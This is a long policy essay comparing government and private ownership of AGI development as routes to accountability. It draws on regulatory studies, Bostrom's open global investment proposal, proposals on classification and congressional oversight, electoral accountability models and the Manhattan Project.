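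Using the same shares to raise money and gain control may also be a mistake. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders, a data scientist unrelated to the senator's campaign, and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's two goals but would pursue them separately. They point to Norway, where they think the state's dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy, and to American public pension funds, which put returns ahead of other public aims. They would raise money through taxes and influence the industry through a public option, meaning AI models that public institutions build to compete with private ones. Switzerland already has such a model, Apertus, which is more transparent than leading commercial models but much less capable.

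Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories under congressional oversight, but only if investors abandoned them. The laboratories would be open and would stop pursuing AGI. This is an attractive picture of an accountable public agency, but it leaves out the military importance, secrecy and race that make an AGI project hard to oversee.

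### From formal to practical answerability

A government project would be formally accountable from its first day, but it is harder to show that officials would have to explain themselves in practice. Voters would need to learn enough about the project to judge it, and care enough for it to affect their votes.

Recent experience with public shareholdings is discouraging, because elected officials made the decisions without explaining them first. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), which supports public ownership, reports that the Trump administration took its stake in Intel with little or no public debate. The administration later announced deals with more than two dozen companies, despite having almost no support from traditional Republicans.

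State-owned companies in other countries have similar problems. The free-market think tank R Street quotes reports by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which found that political interference in such companies led to "unclear lines of responsibility" and "a lack of accountability". Ministers and managers can blame each other. This evidence applies more to a lab with a government majority on its board than to an agency whose single director reports to the president.

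Some socialists object as well. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) calls it close to "pure fantasy" to assume that state control will reflect the popular will, and warns that nationalization would deepen AI's harms under the current administration. It also cites the scholar Cecilia Rikap, who points out that people around the world supplied the data but would get no say in an American project. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project "regardless of the Administration". He has to take that position because an argument from institutions must hold whoever is president.

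He fears a private coup partly because AI would have replaced the employees who might refuse to take part, but the same concern weakens his case for trusting old institutions. He trusts the government partly because generals refuse illegal orders, but AI could replace officers and analysts too. A president who commanded obedient AI systems would face fewer people who could refuse. The record of American institutions in restraining presidents is weaker evidence about such a president, because past presidents needed the cooperation of many more people.

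### Repairing a check or creating one

Supporters can concede much of this and still argue that a government project would be easier to hold accountable. An agency already has overseers with legal authority over it, and Congress can pass laws to strengthen them if they prove weak. For example, it could require Senate confirmation of the project's leaders. For a private lab, someone must first create a public body with the authority to demand answers.

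On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the commitment gives no public authority the task of receiving reports or imposing penalties. In Bovens's terms, the companies were actors with no public forum to answer to.

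The gap began to close quickly, which weakens the reply. Ten days later, the White House task force declared incident reporting compulsory. But an administration can withdraw such a directive as easily as it issued it, and a permanent duty would need an act of Congress. Most fixes to an agency's oversight would also need one, and a president might well veto a law that limited the president's own program. Secrecy makes this harder, because Congress can't fix failures of oversight it doesn't know about.

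Congress's clearest source of leverage over an agency is control of the agency's budget. Unlike a private lab, an agency eventually runs out of money if Congress doesn't renew its funding, so legislators can demand reports in exchange for next year's appropriation. Congress would have less leverage if companies largely financed the project as a joint venture, or if a president assembled it from existing labs under the Defense Production Act, as Ackerman proposes.

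## The case for private labs under law

Opponents of nationalization start by arguing that a private AGI developer is easier to hold to account than a state that has to police itself. A regulator can fine a private lab, take it to court or keep its model off the market, and the company bears the consequences. If the government owns the developer, the regulator has to act against another part of the same government. The argument doesn't require chief executives to be trustworthy, as long as their companies have reason to fear the state.

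### The owner as regulator

The conflict of interest is clearest when the government holds shares in a company it regulates. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of those shares. Modern Diplomacy's *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?* (2026) reports that Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, shares this concern. The OECD and the World Bank advise governments that own companies to keep the jobs of policymaker, regulator and owner clearly separate.

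In 2015, the French state was both lawmaker and shareholder in a dispute with the carmaker Renault. A French law gave double votes to long-term shareholders, including the state, and Renault's board asked shareholders to keep one vote per share instead. The economy minister then spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, enough to block the board's proposal, according to a follow-up article from the R Street Institute. The state had itself written the rule that gave it the extra votes, though supporters of public ownership might reply that an elected government was protecting French jobs.

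A fully state-run AGI project would have no share price to protect. Its overseers could still have a political stake in its success, for example if the president had promised to beat China to AGI.

### Evidence from power plants and waterworks

Environmental law can test the self-policing argument because it applies to both public and private facilities. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. After adjusting for other differences, it found that public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to violate the Clean Air Act and about 20% more likely to be high-priority violators. Public water utilities committed 14% more health violations, such as exceeding a limit on contaminants, and 29% more monitoring violations, such as testing the water too rarely.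 Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the air rules.

When Konisky and Teodoro included all types of facility that report under the Clean Air Act, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. They also found no clear difference in how often regulators took formal action against water utilities.

They explain the pattern through incentives. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, but an agency has to ask politicians for the money. A fine on an agency takes money from the public that the regulator serves, and a regulator can't credibly threaten to close an agency such as the Navy. Agencies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam from the environmental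 laws blocking it.

A later study by economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson followed 2,515 facilities under the Clean Water Act between 1997 and 2016. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* reports that government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private facilities showed no significant change. Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but other government facilities did so less often.

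Regulators can evidently discipline public bodies, although they may meet more resistance than they would from private companies. A federal AGI project would be harder to discipline than a city sewage plant, because the plant's regulators work for a different government, whereas the project and its regulator might both answer to the president. The Justice Department has long held that one executive agency cannot sue another.

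Private ownership would not remove every obstacle to enforcement. Konisky and Teodoro point out that regulators may go easy on agencies whose services they need. If the armed forces relied on a private lab's model, the government could be as unwilling to close that lab as it would be to close the Navy.

### Government control of information

Adam Thierer made a broader case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which the R Street Institute published in June 2026. He rejects both full nationalization and small equity stakes, and would rely on broad taxes and generally applicable regulations. His main concern about accountability is that people increasingly learn about the world through AI models, and if the government owned those models, officials could influence what citizens read about it. In Bovens's terms, the actor would control the information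 that the forum uses to judge it. Thierer's safeguard is many models from competing developers, so that no single owner controls all their output.

Thierer quotes a similar warning from David Sacks, who thinks nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" that is already under way. Sacks fears a "Central Government AI" with power over information, decisions and behavior. Companies can now resist officials, who can in turn investigate them, but neither would have much reason to do so if business and government merged. Sacks is also suspicious of regulation and urged fellow conservatives to think harder about the AI rules they were considering. Thierer leaves more room for the law that is supposed to hold private labs to account.

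Some of Thierer's best examples count against private ownership too. He cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. He also cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. Kahn later helped President Carter abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set airline routes and fares, because he thought the industry had captured it. The broadcasters and airlines were private companies, so private ownership doesn't reliably stop officials from bullying a company or stop a company from capturing its regulator.

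Regulatory capture is a serious risk for AI because the labs are rich and know far more about their technology than most officials do. Anthropic, as Ackerman complained, has promoted a draft law that sets the threshold at which regulators could block its own models. Companies can also lobby for and against a government project, especially as contractors, but the main job of a regulator of private labs would be to oversee the companies lobbying it.

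### Leaving, competing and suing

Private labs also depend on people who can leave. Users can switch to another model, researchers can join a competitor, and investors can sell their shares. Konisky and Teodoro cite research showing that a company caught breaking the rules sometimes loses more in the market than it pays in penalties. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) treats the ability to leave as the main form of accountability and argues that a government stake would weaken it by teaching companies to please politicians instead. Taxpayers could not withdraw their money from a government project as investors can, and its researchers might have nowhere else to go if it had absorbed the other labs.

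But many of the people a lab can harm are not its customers. The Philadelphia police had bought nothing from Anthropic when its model sent them a false tip, so they could not respond by canceling a subscription. Investors can leave a lab for being too cautious as well as for being reckless. Schneier and Sanders argue that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to serve humanity, but market incentives turned their companies into guardians of "future investor value". The people with the most power to leave are few and unelected, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the largest shareholders probably represent a small part of society.

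Competition between private labs gives some protection even to people who aren't their customers. A lab can test a competitor's public model and has a commercial reason to publicize its faults. Regulators can also ask why one company takes a precaution that another calls impossible. A single government project would have no domestic equivalent to compare it with. However, competitors cannot easily test models a lab keeps for internal use, and they may all prefer to hide a fault they share. Competition can also discourage caution, because a lab that holds back a harmful product may lose the sale to someone else.

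People who cannot leave may be able to sue. An injured person can take a private lab to court without any official's permission, whereas a federal project would be immune from suit except where Congress had waived that immunity. A lab that sells shares to the public faces further legal risks. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) lists disclosure requirements, whistleblower rules, activist investors and lawsuits among the reasons labs had avoided the stock market. Those burdens would help outsiders hold a company to account. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, according to Schneier and Sanders.

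### Bostrom's two vetoes

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, wants to build on this corporate model with a proposal he calls *open global investment*. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Their internal oversight would be stricter than a typical large company's; for example, the board might meet more often and have more resources. Each company's home government would set safety rules, and could block a product or halt development of more advanced models. In return, it would promise not to seize the company or impose special punitive taxes on it.

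The company could also decide not to build or release a model, so a dangerous release would need both the company's consent and the government's permission. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto". In a state project, the government would make both decisions.

A second veto helps most when its holder judges independently. Suppose the company and the government would each fail to stop a reckless release one time in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would fail only one time in 25. But if both were afraid of losing to China, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the second veto would add little. Bostrom also counts the government as a single actor, but Congress or a court could sometimes stop a state project against the president's wishes, if they knew about it.

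A veto also doesn't guarantee the public an explanation, since a lab could cancel a model and never disclose what it had found. Part of Bostrom's answer is that he expects a company embedded in civil society to be more transparent than a project run by the "security state". But he also mentions that the company could list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimize disclosure if American rules are too burdensome.

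#### Who would have a say

Bostrom argues that his model would represent the world better than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared control of a national project equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom's model is slightly less unequal on this measure.

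The comparison reverses for American voters. Each citizen has one vote in an election, but the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded stock held in the country, by Bostrom's own figures. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but he argues that they would probably have even less under most realistic alternatives, and that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

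#### What the model concedes

Bostrom also accepts that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves rapidly. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, government representatives inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. These measures would give officials better information, but they would also make the two vetoes less independent, because officials who had worked on a decision with the company would find it harder to condemn it later.

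His protection against seizure creates a similar problem. He wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they have a personal reason to oppose nationalization, but they would also lose money if a regulator delayed a profitable model. Officials who own shares could therefore have the same conflict of interest that Huddleston and DeHaven fear in a government that owns them.

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects other objections. Critics doubt that the United States could credibly promise to leave such a valuable company alone. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds suggests investors still trust the country's financial commitments. Wei Dai objects that the model would reward lab leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom answers that current law doesn't tax people for creating such risks, and that his model is compatible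 with higher taxes as long as they don't approach 100%. Algon judges that open global investment would concentrate power much less than a Manhattan Project for AGI, but would be slightly worse at enforcing safety standards within the project.

### The government this requires

The case for private labs depends on a government that is willing to regulate them and restrained from abusing that power. Several supporters of private labs focus more on the restraint. Huddleston and DeHaven favor enforcing existing laws against concrete harms, but for safety and security they recommend voluntary frameworks and narrower executive powers. A regulator cannot punish a lab for ignoring a voluntary framework, so their policy would remove much of the advantage an independent regulator is supposed to provide. Bostrom's model fits the argument better because it gives the government a clear power to stop a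 lab.

The risk of abuse is real too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for lawful purposes except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to these limits and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that the Pentagon could have canceled the contract and found another supplier. That would have been fairer to Anthropic, but one lab's veto is weak when the government can buy from its competitors.

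Anthropic sued, and Huddleston and DeHaven describe the dispute as partly a fight over constitutional rights. A court could hear the case because Anthropic was legally separate from the government. Inside a government project, the same disagreement would probably have been between an official and a superior, and a judge would have had much less to decide.

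## The case that secrecy and design matter more than ownership

A third view, unlike the cases for public and private control, holds that accountability depends less on who owns an AGI developer than on who outside it can see what it is doing, question it and stop it. A lab that hides its best model from everyone but a few executives may be no more accountable than a secret federal program. Most writers whose work supports this view were not writing about nationalization, but their arguments about secrecy apply to both public and private AGI projects.

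### The double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" for opaque AI inside secret government. She published a book on it in 2025 and outlined the argument in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. One box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from the public. The other is the AI system, because even its programmers usually can't trace how it reached a recommendation. When an agency relies on such a system, outsiders can't see the decision and the officials who made it can't fully explain it. In Bovens's terms, the actor may be both forbidden to give an account and unable to give a good one.

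*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes how the problem affects different overseers. A government lawyer judging whether an operation is legal may need to know what data the model learned from, which is especially hard to trace if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may never learn that an AI tool produced an intelligence report, or how much autonomy a failed weapon had, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Some may not want to investigate, because both parties see AI as vital to competition with China. Courts already defer to the president on most national security questions, and judges have even less to examine when the software is opaque.

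Deeks thinks secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even when officials act in good faith, and that outsiders with different aims can correct for both. She would start with a law modeled on the one for covert actions, which are secret operations abroad that the United States does not acknowledge. The president must approve each covert action and report it to Congress's intelligence committees. Her law would set similar rules for high-risk AI, require notice of certain AI decisions, and ban AI from commanding nuclear weapons. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and an expert oversight board with access to classified information.

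None of this depends on who built the model. A private lab's model enters the double black box when an intelligence agency starts using it, while a government AGI would probably be inside it from the start.

### Reporting on systems that never stop

Patel agrees with much of this but doubts that covert action is a good model. A covert operation is a separate event that someone has to approve, but a battlefield command system may run and produce results continuously, so Congress would have to define which decisions or incidents officials must report. Patel also asks whether legislators would need to see the data or simulations of the system at work, and whether their staff could evaluate them.

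Her objection applies less to building AGI than to using it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a project's technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. Congress could ask for reports at the same points. But once the project's staff rely on the model every day, there may be no obvious event to report.

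Patel would also increase public disclosure. Congress has required the government to review important opinions of the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release. Even with parts blacked out, those opinions showed the public how some surveillance programs worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. She suggests reviewing the court's opinions on AI in the same way and publishing summaries of the most consequential AI systems that agencies use.

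Patel and Deeks also disagree about technology companies. Deeks argued in an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates*, that companies, states and foreign allies can restrain secret government activity because officials need their help. These groups can also object without leaking anything. Patel thinks AI companies are unlikely to do this, since they have pushed agencies to adopt their products and warned that regulation would hamper innovation.

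Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is a partial test of Patel's argument. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Patel's argument gave no reason to expect. But Pentagon head Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. He gave his own department six months to stop using Anthropic's tools. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that the Pentagon was completing an agreement with OpenAI at the same time and warns that the episode may discourage other companies from setting limits.

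The public still learned something from the refusal about how the military wanted to use AI. The refusal also showed how much depends on private negotiation. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls American reliance on contracts to govern military AI "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". A company can give up a contractual limit without asking Congress, and the next supplier may never have asked for one.

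### When companies do the government's work

The two sides can also become so entangled that neither checks the other. Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, argue that the government's growing reliance on companies for national security weakens both legality and transparency. They identify five roles that companies now play:

- **Parts of a security supply chain.** The government involves itself in a company because the country depends on its products.
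- **Enforcers.** Companies police economic security rules, including their own compliance.
- **Proxies.** Companies act for the government in national security matters.
- **Sources of bargaining chips.** The government uses their products as leverage in negotiations.
- **Sources of money.** Companies pay for approvals that are supposed to depend on national security.

The last role is the most troubling for accountability. The Trump administration required semiconductor companies to give it a share of what they earned from sales to China in exchange for export licenses. An official deciding whether a sale is safe then has a financial reason to approve it, and the company has a reason not to complain if the payment is unlawful. Eichensehr and Deeks regard some of the newer arrangements as illegal. They also point out that a company acting for the government has its own interests, so it may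 not do what officials intended.

On this view, soft nationalization, which mixes government and private control, can be less accountable than either a government project or an independent lab. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request. Without a formal order, a court would have had little to review. The company could attribute the delay to the government, while officials could call it the company's choice. In a government project, officials would at least be clearly responsible, and a truly independent lab could be blamed for its own decisions.

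### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, thinks that training AGI in secret is wrong whoever does it. In April 2025 he guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about it. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* gives his prediction that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep capabilities secret for longer because they feared competitors, public anger or an order to stop. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company executives and some White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

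Kokotajlo expects even a private lab to tell the White House about its project. If the president first heard about it from a whistleblower, he might shut it down. If the lab had already asked him to help keep the technology from China, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Although the president is elected, he would not be an effective overseer, because he would lack the expertise to assess the lab's safety claims and each outside expert he consulted could leak the secret.

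The group might have to make decisions that go well beyond engineering, such as whether the AI should side with the company or the government if they disagreed, or whether lawyers could use it against people suing the company. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Soviet spies found out anyway, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did.

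He once thought openness would make the race to AGI more dangerous. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race regardless, and the Chinese government would probably learn what was happening through spying. He now favors keeping the weights secret while making much else public. A developer would publish its best internal results once its models reached agreed scores. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models its own staff use, and publish its argument that it was not endangering people. Its employees could criticize that argument publicly without clearing their comments first.

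Kokotajlo's argument is weakest in its assumption about rivals. A government that knows a project exists may still learn something valuable from its published test results, and he accepts that "bad actors" would find out some things sooner. His proposals would also leave the final decisions with "the same tiny group of biased people". The proposals would do a lot to keep outsiders informed and let them question the project, but accountability would still require outsiders to have some power to impose consequences.

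### Safeguards for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a government project, one of which would give a board that power. The table shows who would use each feature and whether it would make the project accountable to anyone outside it.

| Feature | Who would use it | Outside forum? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules and dissent channels | Staff, project leaders and internal auditors | No |
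| Emergency pauses | Technical staff, senior managers and the president | No, except when a long pause reaches the board |
| Safety board | Technical experts with legal authority over training and internal use | Yes, if its members are independent |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general and an in-house risk team | Partly: an inspector general also reports to Congress |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate government office | No |
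| Research on verifying treaties | A national laboratory, perhaps with foreign partners | Only if a treaty let other countries check the project |
| Plan for automated research | Safety teams, with the board's approval | Only through the board |

The internal features could still prevent accidents. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as workers at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. A longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. But these measures depend on leaders who want to hear bad news. The University of Oxford's comment cites a memorandum in which the Pentagon called moving too slowly a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as intended.

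Under an act of Congress, the board could overrule such leaders by forbidding them to train a larger model or use an existing one for particular research. Before each major step, technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members much as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's are chosen. The president nominates that board's five members and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. The nuclear safety board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject.

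The new board may not be a complete answer. It would not be fully independent, because Hastings-Woodhouse counts it as part of the project's leadership, and it would be even less so if the president could dismiss its members at will. Its authority would also be limited, as far as possible, to technical safety, with strategic uses left to others, so a model could pass every safety check and still help a president spy on political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the danger of concentrated power needs serious attention but leaves it outside the proposal.

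Congress could create a similar board for private labs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a licensing system for AI models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review. Such a system would need new legislation, but so would a binding board for a government project. Public ownership does have one advantage here, since a single project could stop at a risk threshold without a less careful American company overtaking it.

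### Whether ownership changes the secrecy

The law suggests that government ownership would make secrecy much more likely, so it would be misleading to treat the two as separate questions. Under a 2009 White House order, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. That rule would cover everything a federal project produced, but it normally excludes research that a private lab pays for itself.

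Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law to do the same for AI research, and that courts would presume it unconstitutional to block publication in advance. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Officials could keep AI research secret much more easily by nationalizing it than by trying to silence a private lab.

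A government project would almost certainly be classified, partly because fear of espionage is one of the main reasons for having one. But private ownership doesn't rule out classification. A lab that builds a model for the Pentagon may produce classified information, and in June 2026 a White House order told officials to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models.

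Defenders of a government project can reply that private labs also hide their most important work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines models that only the developer's staff can use, so outsiders can't test them. The internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards and more permissions, including the ability to change the company's code or start training runs. California's and New York's laws cover some internal use, but Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that regulators receive summaries of the risks without the underlying test data, and that nobody independently verifies the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, partly in public and partly in private reports to regulators.

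Labs may become more secretive as their models improve. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release. These are predictions from a small group, but labs would have an incentive to keep such models internal because they could use them to get ahead of competitors.

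A private lab's secrecy would still probably end sooner than a government project's. A lab usually has to release something to earn money, and its employees may leak or boast about what it has built. Someone who reveals a trade secret risks a lawsuit and sometimes prosecution, but revealing classified information is more likely to lead to prison. Classification can also last for 25 years or more, far longer than the delay of three to nine months that Kokotajlo estimated for private labs. This advantage of private ownership depends on labs continuing to sell their best models. One interviewee expected them to keep their strongest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained on the stronger models' outputs. Outsiders would then be testing the weaker models, although Congress could require access to the stronger ones without having to declassify them.

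## Can elections discipline a specialized security program?

Supporters' main argument for a government project is that voters could remove the people in charge. But elections control some parts of a president's record much better than others, and an AGI program would be a small and mostly secret part of what a president does.

### Judging by results

Voters can choose between candidates' promises or judge the incumbent's results. Political scientists call judging results *retrospective voting*, and *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) presents an influential model of it. Once in office, a politician has little reason to keep a promise except wanting to be reelected, so voters in the model ignore promises. They set a standard and reelect the incumbent only if results meet it.

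Even well-informed voters have only rough control over officials, because they see results but not the effort behind them. Suppose the result equals the official's effort multiplied by outside conditions, and voters demand a result of 60. In good times, when conditions equal 2, an effort of 30 is enough. In ordinary times, when they equal 1, the official must put in 60. In bad times, when they equal 0.5, the official must put in 120, and if that is more than the job is worth, the official gives up and accepts defeat. Raising the standard gets more work out of officials in good times but makes them give up more often.

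For elections to discipline an AGI program, voters would have to observe its results, trace them to particular officials, and care enough to change their vote. Classification would hide many of the results. Tracing them would be easier than it is for a private lab, because the president would be responsible if the government's own project released a dangerous model. If a company released one, the president could blame the company and the company could blame weak laws. A joint venture between government and industry would lose much of this advantage of public ownership.

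Elections can also discipline officials only if those officials want another term. The Twenty-second Amendment bars President Trump from being elected to a third, so in 2028 voters could punish him only by voting against his party's candidates.

### One vote, many issues

People elect a president for a whole set of policies at once. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) analyzes how this bundling protects unpopular policies that few people base their votes on. For example, 56 of 100 voters might prefer the incumbent on every issue except the AGI program, while 60 oppose the program, 30 of them among those 56 and 30 among the other 44.

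| | Oppose the program | Support the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the incumbent on other issues | 30 | 26 | 56 |
| Prefer the challenger on other issues | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Thirty of the incumbent's supporters oppose the program, but only five care enough to switch. The incumbent still wins, 51 to 49, and the program continues. In a vote on the program alone, it would lose 60 to 40.

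A minority with a lot at stake can strengthen the incumbent's position. Suppose that, of the 14 challenger supporters who like the program, three work for its contractors and switch to the incumbent to protect their jobs. The incumbent now wins 54 to 46. A party can therefore gain votes by pleasing the few people who will vote on the issue, even when most of the public disagrees with them. Besley and Coate had regulated industries in mind, but the same reasoning would apply to the companies and towns that depended on a federal AGI program.

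Besley and Coate tested the idea on the state officials who regulate utilities. Voters elect these regulators in some states, and politicians appoint them in others. Comparing states over time, they found that those with elected regulators had policies more favorable to consumers. In 49 states between 1970 and 1997, electricity rates were lower under elected regulators, who also passed less of the change in utilities' costs on to customers.

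States choose their own systems, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap, and low prices are not always good policy. The example also depends on customers getting an electricity bill every month, and a classified program has no equivalent. If Americans could elect the director of an AGI project, they could vote on it separately from other issues, but they would have little information to vote on. Even the Sanders bill would keep the issues bundled, since politicians would choose the members of its share-voting commission.

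### Credit for disasters that never happen

Safety work is also at an electoral disadvantage because its successes are hard to see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential election returns with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. In elections from 1988 to 2004, doubling relief payments raised the incumbent party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, and conclude that voters push officials to spend too little on preparedness.

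Voters may undervalue disaster prevention, or they may not notice it, because a stronger levee attracts little attention compared with relief money that arrives in the weeks after a storm. Similarly, a president who delayed a powerful model for six months of extra testing would be blamed for falling behind China and get little credit for any accident the testing prevented. If the testing were classified, voters could not give credit at all. Legislators who regulate private labs face much the same incentive, so elections have this weakness under both arrangements.

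Security policy can matter a lot to voters when they can see what is happening. In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of adults named the Iran war among the most important issues for their vote (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In a May poll by Napolitan News Service (2026) that let voters answer in their own words, 24% named Iran, foreign policy or war as the most important issue, close behind the economy at 28%.

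Those figures probably overstate how many votes the war moved. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), also from May, asked likely voters in closely contested districts for their single top priority for Congress, and only 2% chose the conflict with Iran. Many people had also already made up their minds on broader grounds. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July about their coming vote for Congress, 42% described it as a vote against Trump and 22% as a vote for him. Even a war covered daily in the news had to compete with those views of Trump, and a secret research program would be much less likely to sway votes.

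### What voters could know in 1944

The Manhattan Project shows how completely a government can keep a program out of an election. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts its peak workforce at about 130,000 and compares it in scale to the American car industry. When Americans re-elected Franklin Roosevelt on November 7, 1944, the project had been under way for more than two years. The government first told the public about it nine months later, on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

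Like most voters, most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million for the bomb, with only seven or eight members aware of it. According to the National Constitution Center, leaders hid the money in appropriations bills and told other members that it was for the war effort and could not be questioned. Harry Truman, then a senator, started asking about the unexplained spending, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop.

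The secrecy was not perfect. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote in a memorandum (Patterson 1945) that he and General George Marshall had discussed the project with a House subcommittee in closed sessions, in general terms and off the record. He added that members of Congress had "heard a good deal about the project from their constituents", which he thought unsurprising because the project involved some 120,000 people. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports more than 1,500 leak investigations.

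During the Manhattan Project, a voter in Tennessee could have seen that the government had seized land and was building something enormous at Oak Ridge, but had no way to learn that it was for an atomic bomb, let alone to judge whether Roosevelt should be building one. Many of the project's own workers first learned its purpose from the radio. Atomic Archive considers it an overwhelming advantage that secrecy let officials decide "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations", which include the next election.

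Truman became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, so he had never run for the office when he ordered the use of the atomic bomb. The next national election was in November 1946, after Congress had passed a law putting atomic energy under a civilian commission. Truman did not run for president until 1948.

Officials did worry about how the public would later judge them. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that if the Manhattan Project failed, relentless investigation and criticism would follow. Expecting such scrutiny can restrain officials even while a program is secret. But Byrnes feared having nothing to show for the money, and that fear gives officials a reason to finish and use a weapon as well as to spend carefully.

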